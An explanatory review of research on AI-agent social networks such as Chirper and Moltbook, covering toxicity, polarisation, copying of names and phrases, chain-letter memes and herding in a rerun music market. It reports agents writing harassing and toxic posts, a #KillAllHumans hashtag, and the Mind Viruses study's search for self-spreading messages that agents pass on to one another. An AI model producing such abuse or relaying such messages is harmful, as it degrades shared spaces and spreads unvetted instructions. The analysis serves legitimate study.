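Agents almost never downvote each other on Moltbook, but they could still write hostile posts and comments. Researchers first studied such hostility at scale on Chirper.ai, a Twitter-like network for agents only that opened in April 2023. A person writes a short description of an agent, and a language model then chooses whether the agent posts, comments, likes or follows. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) reports that the agents at first ran on ChatGPT. Other models later produced much of the site's content. Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, attribute 48 percent of it to Nous-Capybara, an open model, and 35 percent to GPT-3.5-Turbo.

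### Abuse on Chirper and Mastodon

Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network*, compared Chirper with Mastodon, a Twitter-like network for people. They collected about 7.8 million posts and comments from 65,856 agents, and 16 million Mastodon posts from 2024. A quarter of the Mastodon posts came from accounts marked as bots. The number of Mastodon users is 117,000 in the paper's summary but 177,355 in its data section.

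Classifiers from Google and OpenAI scored each text from 0 to 1 in twelve categories of abuse, and the researchers counted texts scoring above 0.5 as abusive. Harassment was the most common category on Chirper, at 1.5 percent of texts, compared with 0.4 percent for Mastodon's bots. Toxicity followed at 1.3 percent, profanity and violence at 0.8 percent each, and insults at 0.6 percent.

These five categories ranked in nearly the same order among agents as among Mastodon's human users, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents become more abusive in the ways that people do, which would fit the learned-norm explanation. But five categories can be ordered in only 120 ways, and five of those would match at least this well. The categories also overlap: most insults are toxic too, so toxicity would outrank insults in almost any collection of posts.

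Much of the abuse can be traced to the descriptions that creators gave their agents. About 15 percent of agents had abusive descriptions, and these agents wrote more than half of the harassing texts. Still, 31 percent of the agents with harmless descriptions posted abuse at least once. Coppolillo and colleagues had a language model read the descriptions of agents that had written toxic replies, and it found no instruction to be toxic in about 68 percent of them.

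Abusive posts received about as many comments as other posts (0.7 percent more on average), and harassing posts received 15 percent fewer. On average, 16.7 percent of the comments under abusive posts were themselves abusive, compared with 2.0 percent under other posts. Chirper lets creators send their agents to comment on a particular post, so people may have started some of these exchanges.

Coppolillo and colleagues argue that exposure to toxic posts makes agents toxic. They counted an agent as exposed to a post only if it commented on it, and labelled the most toxic tenth of texts as toxic. The more posts an agent had commented on, the likelier it was to have written a toxic comment, and by 150 posts this was practically certain. But the same curve would appear if exposure had no effect, because every comment is another chance to write something toxic. If each comment has a fixed 2 percent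 chance, the probability of at least one toxic comment in n is:

1 − 0.98^n

That is 18 percent after 10 comments and 95 percent after 150. Toxic posts raised the probability more than harmless ones did. This agrees with the Mastodon comparison but doesn't show whether agents were reacting to the abuse or to the subject of the posts.

Zhu and colleagues found that 76 percent of agents on Chirper belonged to a single group in which a chain of follows leads from any agent to any other. The average clustering coefficient was 0.095, meaning that only about a tenth of the possible links among an agent's contacts existed. Agents that often posted abuse had more followers than others but followed fewer accounts.

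### Similar agents and political camps

Hashemi and Macy tracked 32,000 English-language Chirper agents from April 2023 to May 2024. To measure homophily, the tendency of similar accounts to connect, they averaged the embeddings of each agent's posts and compared agents by cosine similarity. Agents were 1.22 times as similar to members of their own cluster as to outsiders. When an agent began following an account, the two were already more similar by a factor of 1.91, so influence after connecting can't fully explain the similarity.

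The similarity between connected agents then grew about sixfold over a year, which Hashemi and Macy interpret as social influence. It also grew among 4,805 agents that had no description, so shared instructions don't explain it. But a site-wide change could have made all agents write more alike, whether or not they were connected. Chirper replaced or added models over time, and the researchers found that its posts became easier for a detector to identify as AI-written. Comparing connected agents with pairs of unconnected agents over the same months would help to distinguish social influence from a site-wide change.

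About 31 percent of agents had at least one post that Google's classifier scored above 0.5 for toxicity, but toxic agents had only a weak tendency to connect with each other. Hashemi and Macy measured this tendency with the assortativity coefficient, which is 0 if agents connect without regard to a trait and 1 if they connect only to others that share it. The coefficient for toxicity was 0.064, about half what an earlier study by Saveski and colleagues found for people on Twitter.

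To measure political leaning, the researchers selected posts containing any of 253 political terms. Three versions of GPT-4o mini, instructed to judge as a liberal, a conservative and a moderate, voted on each post's leaning. This left 1,988 agents with at least five political posts and a clear leaning.

| Measure | Chirper | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation (how one-sided an agent's links are) | 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.42 |
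| Assortativity | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Links within a side, relative to chance | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| Links between sides, relative to chance | 0.34 | 0.53 |

The first row seems to show a community far more divided than human ones, and Hashemi and Macy conclude that ideological polarisation is stronger on Chirper. But 1,678 of the agents were liberal and only 310 conservative. If the measure runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for links to one side only, an agent that connected at random would have links that were 84 percent liberal and would score:

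2 × |0.84 − 0.5| ≈ 0.69

Most of the 0.78 could therefore come from the shortage of conservatives. Assortativity, which adjusts for unequal group sizes, is much lower among the agents than among people.

By contrast, the last row shows that links between the sides were rarer than on human networks. This could be consistent with the low assortativity if conservative agents had few links of any kind. On this evidence, Chirper had a large liberal majority and a poorly connected conservative minority rather than two camps.

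The majority may reflect the models' default views, which also pulled agents leftwards in some simulated debates, or the characters that people chose to create. In a sample split equally between the two sides, a classifier that read only an agent's description predicted its side with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy out of 100) of 64. Adding the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbours raised the score to 69. The descriptions evidently helped to predict an agent's side, and the neighbours added a little, either because they influenced the agent or because it had chosen to follow similar accounts.

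Hashemi and Macy also report that agents split into two opposing groups over humans. They scored each post about humans as +1, 0 or −1 and averaged the scores for each agent. An agent with one such post can only score +1, 0 or −1, so the method itself partly produces the two peaks at the extremes. The prominent hashtag #KillAllHumans involved 91 agents, while #AIRights involved 1,833.

### Insults on Moltbook

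Feng and colleagues had a small OpenAI model label Moltbook posts and comments for conflict, which they defined as insulting or confrontational language aimed at someone else, excluding mere disagreement. Moltbook posts contained about as much conflict as posts in a Reddit sample, but Moltbook comments contained much less than Reddit comments. Conflict was more common in comments than in posts on Reddit, but not on Moltbook.

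Most hostile comments received no reply, and the replies that did come were mostly neutral. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents shun hostile accounts. But comments of any kind seldom receive replies on Moltbook, so the silence may not be a reaction to hostility. To support their conclusion, the researchers would need to show that hostile comments get fewer replies than friendly ones.

Zerhoudi and colleagues report even less conflict. Their classifier, trained on human debates, found disagreement in 0.01 percent of the relations between posts and comments, and no argumentative connection in 65 percent. Disagreement is normally more common than insults, so a disagreement rate this far below Feng and colleagues' figure suggests that the classifier missed a great deal of it.

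Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, measured negative sentiment, which is broader than hostility and includes complaints and sadness. In 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments up to 6 May, negative posts received an average of 1.54 comments, 3.6 times as many as neutral ones. The researchers compare this with the attention that people give to negative content. Post length might explain some of the difference, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts with comments or votes averaged 147 words and ignored posts 34. Minting code probably also lowers the average number of comments on neutral posts.

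Ben chaabane and colleagues also argue that agents neutralise negativity, because most replies to negative texts are neutral. But when they tested this by shuffling which replies were paired with which texts, the results suggested a different interpretation.

| Replies to negative texts | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual replies | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Replies paired at random | 19.7% | 53.8% | 26.5% |

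The neutral share is the same in both rows, so agents were no more neutral towards negative texts than towards anything else. But negative replies became more common and positive ones rarer. A small number of accounts contributed much of this shift. Without the most active tenth of agents, the negative share of actual replies fell to 23.5 percent.

### Contagion or a heated subject

Insults followed the same pattern. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7 percent of comments on hostile Moltbook posts were also hostile, compared with 3.6 percent on other posts. After a hostile early comment, the share of hostile comments rose from 11.1 to 25.9 percent. They describe conflict as contagious, which would fit the copying explanation.

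However, a hostile opening also suggests that the thread's subject is heated. Suppose that agents never influence each other, that one thread in ten is about a heated subject, and that each comment has a 20 percent chance of being hostile in those threads and a 2 percent chance in all others.

| First comment | Chance that the thread is heated | Chance that a later comment is hostile |
|---|---|---|
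| Hostile | 53% | 11.5% |
| Not hostile | 8% | 3.5% |

These made-up figures assume no contagion, yet they come close to the real ones. A single quarrelsome account that comments repeatedly in one thread would have a similar effect.

Hostility on Moltbook seems to vary by topic. *Humans welcome to observe*, an early study by Jiang and colleagues, classed 27 percent of 44,000 posts as harmful, a wider category than hostile. According to a summary of the study in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026), the share was higher in discussions of governance.

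Isolating contagion requires keeping the subject of a discussion fixed and changing only the hostility. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a design. Its simulated discussions start from posts on r/politics, and each runs twice with the same random seed. The first agent is told to be toxic in one run and given neutral instructions in the other, so a systematic difference in later replies must trace back to that agent. The other agents might still be following a learned norm of answering provocation in kind, rather than copying the first agent's tone. Replies aimed at a third party who had provoked nobody would be better evidence of copying.

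### The complaints about minting

Moltbook's agents complained about the flood of token-minting posts on 9 February. Feng and colleagues found minting posts in 47 of 160 communities that had nothing to do with tokens. They then collected 886 posts that discussed the minting in ordinary language and classed 305 of them, or 34 percent, as complaints. One agent wrote "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", referring to the format of the minting code.

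| | Flooded communities | Other communities |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 47 | 113 |
| Discussed the minting | 30 | 60 |
| Complained about it | 21 | 30 |

Feng and colleagues treat the complaints as norm enforcement that crossed community boundaries. Enforcement usually means confronting or penalising the offender, but these complaints were separate posts about the minting, and the study doesn't report whether any minting account read them, lost votes or stopped. Many of those accounts were presumably running scripts that would not have responded. There was about one complaint for every 2,000 minting posts.

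Shared annoyance is a simpler explanation for the boundary-crossing, if it means only that agents objected to the same thing for the same reason. Agents read a feed that can mix posts from the whole site, so an agent in a philosophy community that had not been flooded could still find its feed full of code. The complaint about the 90 percent described a feed rather than a community. Among communities that discussed the minting, 70 percent of the flooded ones and 50 percent of the others complained, a gap that chance could produce about 7 percent of the time.

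The agents may also have learned to complain this way in training. Forum users have long complained about spam, and the models have seen many examples of how they respond to pages of repeated code. The agents could still have shared an annoyance at the feed and expressed it in words learned from training. Some may also have copied the first complaints once these were visible. Dating each complaint and checking what its author had just read would show how many agents complained before seeing another agent do so.

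Replies to an offender would be stronger evidence of enforcement. Feng and colleagues cite a study by Manik and Wang, who found that posts telling agents to take some action were more likely to attract replies warning against unsafe behaviour. Those replies reach the offender, but post-training also teaches assistants to write such warnings in response to risky instructions, so they need not come from a norm that the community developed.

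### Looking for a pile-on

In a pile-on, many accounts attack one account within a short time. The complaints about minting shared a target, but it was a token scheme, not an account. Feng and colleagues describe threads with hostile comments but don't count how many accounts wrote them. On Chirper, a post with one abusive comment out of six would match the average for abusive posts, but it wouldn't be a pile-on.

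Some bursts of comments on Moltbook look more like pile-ons. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts by accounts with negative karma averaged 63 comments, which they attribute to provocative accounts setting off waves of automated replies. The largest thread had 99,463 comments by the site's own count, on a post with two upvotes. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds. But the researchers did not measure how hostile these waves were, and a wave can come from very few accounts, as happened with the four linked accounts. The typical thread had too few commenters for a pile-on, but this does not rule out pile-ons in the largest threads.

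A search found no study that directly measures pile-ons among agents. The closest was *GroupGuard* (2026), which models groups of malicious agents that repeatedly attack one agent's credibility, whether or not that agent is right. The researchers give the attackers this goal, so the study doesn't test whether agents would gang up on another agent unprompted.

As a first test, researchers could count the hostile accounts per target, the usual measure of a pile-on, in the existing Moltbook archives, treating accounts with the same owner as one. The same count on Reddit would show whether agents pile on less often than people or just comment less on each other.

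### Why agents are less hostile than people

Research cited by Coppolillo and colleagues finds that antisocial behaviour on human forums grows through repeated encounters, and that people adopt toxic language more or less readily depending on whether it comes from their own group or a rival one. Moltbook's agents, by contrast, seldom meet the same account twice in conversation or return to their own threads, so the target of an insult is rarely there to answer it, and a quarrel would have trouble developing even if the agents were hostile.

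Post-training probably lowers hostility as well. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) found that agents playing assigned characters in Reddit discussions were less toxic than the people, and that Moltbook's agents were less toxic still. The Reddit comparison is more useful because Moltbook's threads covered different subjects, often AI itself. It shows that agents remain milder when responding to human discussions, so Moltbook's design can't be the only cause. Neither comparison included base models, so neither can show that post-training caused the difference.

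The mildness is also easy to override. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), agents imitating social media users rarely wrote toxic replies until the researchers gave them examples of the user's past comments. Gemini models then often exceeded the human level of toxicity. A polite default therefore offers limited protection on a forum, where agents always read other accounts' comments.

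Instructions can also reduce agents' stated willingness to share toxic posts. Hashemi and Macy asked 500 Chirper agents with a history of toxic posts whether they would share one of those posts again. Half of the agents first read a sentence telling them to consider how it might affect others' emotions, and they were 43 percent less willing than the rest. The researchers did not check what the agents posted afterwards.

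## June to September 2026: how phrases, names and memes spread by copying

Moltbook's archives show what agents wrote but rarely what they had read first, so when a habit spreads through a thread, it is hard to tell whether the agents copied each other or reacted in the same way to the same subject. In June 2026, thousands of short-lived AI agents left notes for one another on a small public wiki while taking timed tests. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) uses the wiki's saved edits to reconstruct what each agent could see before it wrote.

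An agent could see the page it was editing and a feed of recent edits across the wiki, newest first. It typically made about five edits over two hours and remembered nothing afterwards. The researchers studied 1,201 usernames and treated each as one agent, although an agent could change its name.

### Three choices on a wiki

About a third of the agents began by creating a page, and the rest added to an existing one. When agents added to a page that was new to them, they picked one that appeared in the last 100 lines of the feed 89 percent of the time. A page that accounted for a fifth of those lines got about a fifth of the choices. The number of agents who had already written on a page mattered much less. Among equally visible pages, having a few authors roughly doubled a page's chances of being picked, but having fifty did not raise them further.

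A simulation without language produced almost the same crowding as the wiki. Each simulated agent created a page 26 percent of the time and otherwise picked a random line from the last 100 in the feed. In the simulation, 2.8 percent of pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1 percent on the wiki. Pages become busy because every edit puts them back at the top of the feed, where the next agent is likely to find them.

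Agents also had to choose a username. They built names from pieces such as "Research", "Helper" and "Scout", and the 1,201 names contain 4,128 pieces but only 256 different ones. If 20% of the latest thirty names included "Scout", about 20% of newcomers used it too. The latest thirty names predicted a newcomer's choice far better than the thirty before them (coefficients of 0.83 and 0.19). The names of agents who wrote on the page where the newcomer first wrote predicted the choice better than the names in the feed did (0.64 and 0.37).

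De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia compared these names with a neutral copying model, in which no piece is more attractive than any other. Each newcomer in the model builds a name from three pieces. For each piece, it has a 93 percent chance of copying from one of the last thirty names and a 7 percent chance of inventing a new one. The simulated names contained 252 different pieces, and the most common appeared 477 times, compared with 432 times on the wiki.

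The number of different pieces matches almost automatically, because the researchers chose 7 percent partly to match it (1,201 names × 3 pieces × 0.07 = 252). The same setting also reproduces the rest of the distribution, from pieces that one agent used to pieces that hundreds used, and this match is more informative.

Finally, the researchers looked at how agents worded their messages and found 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test. Agents again tended to write each form about as often as they saw it. In 348 instances, one form was more common on the page and the other was more common in recent uses elsewhere, and the agent used the page's more common form 72 percent of the time. The 17 pairs exclude any in which one form had almost completely replaced the other, so they may understate how far the agents agreed.

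### How habits and copying combine

The researchers describe the choice of wording with one equation:

P(A) = a + (1 − a − b)r

P(A) is the probability that an agent writes form A, and r is A's share of the uses it can see. The other two numbers describe the agent's own habits: a is the probability that it writes A when it sees only form B, and b is the probability that it writes B when it sees only A. If both are zero, the agent writes each form in proportion to how often it sees it.

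Suppose a and b are both 0.14. An agent that sees only A writes A with probability 0.14 + 0.72 × 1 = 0.86. An agent that sees equal numbers of A and B writes A with probability 0.5, and one that sees only B writes A with probability 0.14.

Now suppose that agents arrive in groups, and each group sees only what the previous one wrote. The average share of A stops changing when agents write A exactly as often as they see it:

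r = a + (1 − a − b)r

(a + b)r = a

r = a / (a + b)

With a and b both at 0.14, A's long-run share is one half. If every agent starts with A, its average share falls to 86 percent, then 76, then 69, and keeps approaching 50. If a is 0.21 and b is 0.07, A ends up with three-quarters of the uses, even if every agent started with B. The agents' habits therefore set the direction of drift, and even weak habits eventually outweigh the starting shares.

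Copying determines how long that takes. On the wiki it could take very long, because old text stayed on the page and continued to influence newcomers. If agents respond to every earlier use on a page, the expected gap between A's share and its long-run value shrinks roughly as n^−(a + b), where n is the number of uses so far. The fitted values of a + b give very different speeds:

| Type of wording | Example | Average a + b | Growth in uses needed to halve an early imbalance |
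|---|---|---|---|
| Typographic habits | "1,234" or "1234" | 0.28 | About 12 times |
| Near-synonyms | "deadline" or "horizon" | 0.23 | About 20 times |
| Terms coined on the wiki | "R4" or "#4" | 0.09 | About 2,200 times |

Agents typically stopped editing a page about an hour after its first edit, so few pages came close to the long-run share. Most kept whatever their first editors happened to write. Conventions therefore varied from page to page, and two uses on the same page were 19 percentage points more likely to match than two uses on different pages, compared with 15 points in the simulation. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia conclude that whoever writes first can steer the agents that follow, especially with newly coined terms.

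### Copying or having the same task

The agents' tasks could explain some of these patterns without any copying. Many agents received the same task at about the same time. If a fifth of them needed figures from one source, about a fifth of recent edits would be on that source's pages, and about a fifth of newcomers would need those pages too. The tasks may also have influenced usernames. "OECD" became popular in usernames on 20 June, and the OECD was a source of test questions. Agents that wrote on the same page usually shared a task, which could be why the names of a page's authors predicted a newcomer's name better than the feed did.

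The near-perfect match between what agents saw and what they wrote also depends partly on how the researchers combined the data. Even if no agent copied, 90 percent might put commas in large numbers and 10 percent might write "CONFIRMED" in capitals. Pages would then contain those forms at rates of 90 and 10 percent, and newcomers would use them at the same rates. On a graph of what agents saw against what they wrote, both points would fall exactly on the line for perfect copying.

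The values of a and b largely avoid this problem, because the researchers fitted them separately for each pair of forms. They imply a slope of 0.72 for typographic habits, which indicates weaker copying than the 0.86 from combining all the pairs.

Fixed habits can't explain why recent names had more influence than slightly older ones, or why pages differed from each other. Coined terms are the strongest evidence of copying. The agents' tasks are unlikely to explain why they wrote "R4" on one page and "#4" on another. Agents that saw only "#4" on the page wrote "R4" 5 percent of the time.

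### Shared vocabulary in a controlled experiment

An experiment can control for shared tasks by giving every agent the same one. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) ran 448 trials in which twelve agents with assigned characters spent six rounds debating a question of platform policy, such as whether to label AI content. In a quarter of the trials, agents saw only the topic. In another quarter, they also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by other agents' likes. The other half of the trials added posts that pushed one side of the argument.

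The researchers compared the words in the agents' final posts on a scale where 1 means identical word use. Seeing other agents' posts raised the average similarity by 0.008 in four smaller models and 0.011 in three larger ones. These increases are tiny, but they appeared for all four topics and six of the seven models. Because the agents in the control group saw no posts, the experiment doesn't show whether ranking posts by likes had any effect beyond that of reading them.

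The feed affected opinions less reliably. In the smaller models, it made minority opinions slightly less likely to survive, but the result for the larger models was inconclusive.

The effect on vocabulary looks very weak compared with the wiki results, partly because the two studies measured different things. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia looked only at places where an agent had to pick one of two forms, while Usman and Williamson compared whole posts by characters with opposing views. Usman and Williamson's measure also gives a word less weight the more posts it appears in, so it would understate the spread of a catchphrase that all twelve agents adopted.

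Usman and Williamson showed agents the same number of persuasive posts from either one account or four, and found no reliable difference in how much the agents' opinions changed. Similarly, on the wiki, the amount of visible text mattered more than how many agents had written it.

### Templates and chain letters on Moltbook

Holtz found that 34.1 percent of messages on Moltbook in its first three and a half days were exact duplicates. One text that began "we are drowning in text" appeared 2,623 times, and another advertised a cryptocurrency. Holtz says seven such templates made up 16.1 percent of all messages, but the listed counts add up to 9,639, or about 7.5 percent.

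Holtz also concludes that agents repeated templates word for word rather than adapting them, because only 0.2 percent of randomly paired distinct messages had very similar vocabulary. But random pairs are a poor way to find variations on a meme. If 4.5 percent of distinct messages were versions of one joke, only about 0.2 percent of random pairs (0.045 × 0.045) would contain two of them. Agents could therefore have adapted templates a fair amount and still produced Holtz's figure.

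Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, tried to trace how phrases spread through Moltbook up to 20 February. They counted a phrase of two to five words as a cascade if at least two agents used it, and found 10,323 cascades. Cascade sizes were heavy-tailed, with an exponent of 2.57. However, two agents can easily write the same two words independently. The study recorded 8.6 million adoptions by 90,704 agents, about 95 per agent, which suggests that many of the phrases were ordinary English.

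Their results on repeated exposure also conflict, although the researchers describe both as signs of saturation. In one analysis, agents became more likely to use a phrase as they saw it more often, though each extra sighting had a smaller effect. In the other, each extra sighting was associated with a 47 percent lower rate of adoption.

Posts with an explicit request to pass them on are easier to trace. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) searched about 700,000 Moltbook posts, after removing token-minting spam, and found roughly 2,000 such posts from about 400 accounts. They then looked for other posts that shared these posts' links, unusual names, wording or meaning.

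The most prominent meme was a chain letter that asked agents to post in a submolt called askmoltys and to attach the same request to everything they posted afterwards. Seven accounts, posting at the same steady rate, wrote most of the copies. Some other agents complied, but the copies stopped soon after the seven accounts did. The request had reached readers of the original accounts, but there was no sign that those readers passed it on to anyone else. A meme can sustain itself only if each account that picks it up passes it to at least one more on average, and this one fell far short.

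Crustafarianism, a mock religion that a person may have started, spread slightly more. One account wrote most of the posts about it, and others kept posting about it for a while after that account slowed down. But fewer than ten posts by other agents repeated the instructions for joining. Some agents may have posted about it because their owners had seen it elsewhere.

### What happens to a message in the retelling

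Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested whether a message can survive a long chain of agents. In their simulation, each agent talked privately with the next and then lost its conversation history, keeping only its files. The researchers used an automated search to find messages that agents would pass on, so the results show what is possible but not how often it happens.

Some messages survived ten retellings, but their content often changed. An appeal for AI rights turned into a general promise to treat other minds as real. A message about AI's dependence on American technology became a note about the Linux servers the agents ran on. The agents kept passing messages on at about the same rate even when little of the original idea remained. Messages lasted better when they included an instruction to copy the text exactly.

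When the researchers repeated the search on a private copy of Moltbook, they found no message that spread through posts alone. They suggest that agents trusted posts less than private messages and that unrelated posts diluted the effect. Adding a warning about self-spreading messages to the agents' instructions stopped nearly all the spread in private conversations.

Wiki conventions were easier to copy than chain letters. An agent that adopted "R4" was already writing a note for its own purposes and only had to follow the wording on the page. To pass on a chain letter, an agent has to remember the request and act on it later, in a different place.

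That difference may also explain why a finding by Li, Li and Zhou seems to contradict the wiki study. They found that commenting on a Moltbook post did not make an agent's later posts more like it. On the wiki, text had little influence once it had scrolled out of view, so agents could copy what is in front of them without any lasting effect on their later posts.

### Do communities teach agents their vocabulary?

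Moltbook's communities, called submolts, developed more distinct vocabularies over time. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 submolts over 18 weeks. The average difference between their word frequencies rose from 0.39 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 means identical. Some of that rise may be an artefact of falling activity, since small samples of text differ more from each other than large ones do, even when they come from the same source.

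The researchers argue that communities become distinct because they attract and keep suitable agents, not because agents learn the local vocabulary. Agents that stayed for at least ten weeks did not become more alike. Newcomers' first posts already resembled their chosen community (average similarity 0.47) more than a random one (0.34). Agents whose posts fitted in also stayed slightly longer (3.7 weeks compared with 3.4).

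Immediate copying would explain the first-post result equally well. An agent may read a submolt before posting there, and the wiki agents matched the local wording the first time they used a term. If agents adapt before their first post, their later posts will show no further convergence. Much of the similarity could also come from the subject, because almost anyone who posts in a cybersecurity community will write about cybersecurity.

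Li, Han and colleagues tested whether agents' public profiles explained the match and found that they accounted for only 5.6 percent of the variation. That rules out public profiles as the main cause, but it doesn't show whether the match came from sorting or copying. Goyal and colleagues' comparison of five communities is some evidence for sorting, because agents active in several of them made those communities sound more alike. If the agents had copied each community perfectly, the communities would have stayed distinct.

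### How people copy first names

De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia compare their agents' usernames to human first names. Researchers have tested neutral copying on first names for over twenty years. *Random copying in space* (2011) describes a simple version of the model, in which babies receive names drawn at random from those already in use. On average no name gains or loses popularity, so any rise or fall is due to chance. According to *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019), Hahn and Bentley found that this process could explain the distribution of the 1,000 most common American baby names in each decade of the twentieth century.

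*Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (Newberry and Plotkin, 2021), however, studied the names of 245 million Americans born since 1935 and found changes over time that neutral copying would not produce. Names given to more than one baby in 100 tended to decline by 1.6 percent a year, while names given to about one in 10,000 grew by 1.4 percent. The same pattern appeared in France, Norway and the Netherlands. One likely reason is that parents abandon names that are becoming too common.

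The wiki agents showed no obvious dislike of common names. A username that signals membership of a group may help an agent looking for assistance, whereas parents often want a name to set their child apart. But the evidence that the agents' names fit the neutral model comes from their overall distribution, and the same kind of evidence had made human names look neutral. Analysing how the agents' names changed over time might reveal preferences among them too.

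It could also mislead, because under the wiki equation with a and b at 0.14, a form with a 90 percent share falls to 79 percent in the next group even though no agent avoids it for being popular. Newberry and Plotkin make a similar point about dog breeds, whose rise and fall can suggest that owners dislike common breeds when they are actually attracted to new ones.

Papal names show even more clearly that a good fit between totals and random copying doesn't mean the people or agents involved chose without thinking. Popes choose their names with great care, usually to honour a predecessor. In *Quo nomine vis vocari?*, Lappo and Rosenberg (2026) tested the sequence of 265 papal names as it stood after each pope from the 44th onwards. The names were consistent with random copying in 83 of the 222 tests. In the other 139 tests, popes had favoured common names more than random copying would predict.

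The wiki study has an advantage over most research on names because it shows what each agent could see when it made its choice. Nobody has a comparable record of the names parents had recently heard when they named their children.

### What copying leaves for learned norms

Copying can explain why one page used "R4" and another "#4", but not how either term arose. An agent had to write each form first, presumably drawing on what it had learned about abbreviations in training. Usernames built from "Research" and "Helper" presumably arose the same way. Training also gives agents the habits that a and b measure, which determine which form becomes more common in the long run.

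Models may learn to copy from their training text. Most documents use the same term for the same thing throughout, so a model that predicts text well will predict a sixth "R4" on a page that already has five. It could have learned this from manuals and novels as easily as from forums. Post-training may then strengthen the tendency to follow recent examples. The naming game's comparison of base and post-trained Llama 3.1 is weak evidence for this, because it measured how often agents repeated their own successes, not how often they copied others.

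Agents can settle on a local term without knowing how forum users behave, so learned norms add little to the explanation of arbitrary matters such as abbreviations. Norms may matter much more when agents choose whether to mock a newcomer or join an argument, because models could have strong habits of their own there. The wiki study didn't examine such choices.

Researchers could use the same equation to test them, with A as a hostile reply and r as the share of hostile replies already in the thread. They could show agents copies of one thread that differ only in r, and estimate a and b for models trained with and without forum text. If forum text raised a, agents would be starting quarrels because of what they learned from people. If it raised only the slope, 1 − a − b, they would have learned from forum text to join quarrels already under way.

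## Autumn 2026: classic human experiments rerun on agent populations

Agents on the wiki mostly copied what they could see, but no group of people has done the same work on the same pages for comparison. Earlier experiments on people can provide human results to compare with, and in the second half of 2026 several teams repeated well-known ones with agents as the participants.

### The Music Lab

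Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), tried to explain why hit songs are far more successful than the rest yet so hard to predict. 14,341 people visited a website called the Music Lab, where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

Some participants, who made up the independent world, saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers measured a song's appeal by its share of these participants' downloads. They randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight other worlds, where participants also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. The eight worlds had the same songs and similar people, so when a song succeeded in one and failed in another, the difference came from chance variation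 in downloads and how later visitors reacted to it.

The team ran the experiment twice. The first version showed songs in a grid in random order, so the download counts were the only sign of what others liked. The second listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. In both versions, popular songs were more popular and success was less predictable than in the independent world, and the effect was stronger with the ranked column. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

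### The same market with 168,480 agents

In October, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the market for agents running on 13 models (*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*). They used a music generator to create 48 new songs, so that no model could have read about them, and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It chose four of the 48 titles, read those lyrics and decided which to recommend. Every recommendation added one to the count that the next agent saw.

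Each model had 17 worlds. In the one independent world, 1,440 agents saw no counts. In eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents, the agents saw counts beside titles listed in random order. In eight "strong influence" worlds of the same size, they saw the counts beside titles sorted by count.

Hashemi and colleagues measured two things. Divergence is how far a world's results depart from the independent world:

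D = Σ p_i × log(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i is song i's share of recommendations in the world with counts, and q_i is its share in the independent world. If the shares are identical, D is zero. Unpredictability is the average gap in a song's share between two worlds with counts, taken over all pairs of worlds and all songs. A made-up market with two songs shows the difference, using natural logarithms:

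| | Share of song A | Share of song B | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent world | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| World 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.23 |
| World 2 | 10% | 90% | 0.55 |

Each song's share differs by 80 percentage points between worlds 1 and 2, so unpredictability is 0.8. If world 2 had also ended at 90 to 10, unpredictability would be zero, although both worlds would still diverge by 0.23. The naming game had a similar outcome with Llama 3.1. Every group settled on the same letter, although single agents had no clear preference.

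### More herding than among people

Average divergence among the agents was about nine times the human value under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. The ratio fell because sorting the songs affected people more. Sorting raised the agents' average divergence by about 65 percent, and the two ratios imply that human divergence rose to between three and four times its value under weak influence. People strongly favour the top of a list, whereas most of the models chose almost evenly from all 48 positions when they saw no counts. Agents in an earlier simulation had mostly engaged with whatever came first in their feed.

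Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, diverged more than eight times as far. Models that reason step by step before answering generally herded less, as did models that scored higher on a general capability index. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between capability and divergence was −0.85, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. It is hard to tell whether capability or reasoning matters more, because there were only 13 models and most of the high capability scores came from reasoning models.

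Unpredictability followed a similar pattern. Non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

Hashemi and colleagues also compared two predictors of a song's later success, its share in the independent world and its share among the first 30 participants in its own world. The table gives the correlations for people and three of the models.

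| | Independent world, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Independent world, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

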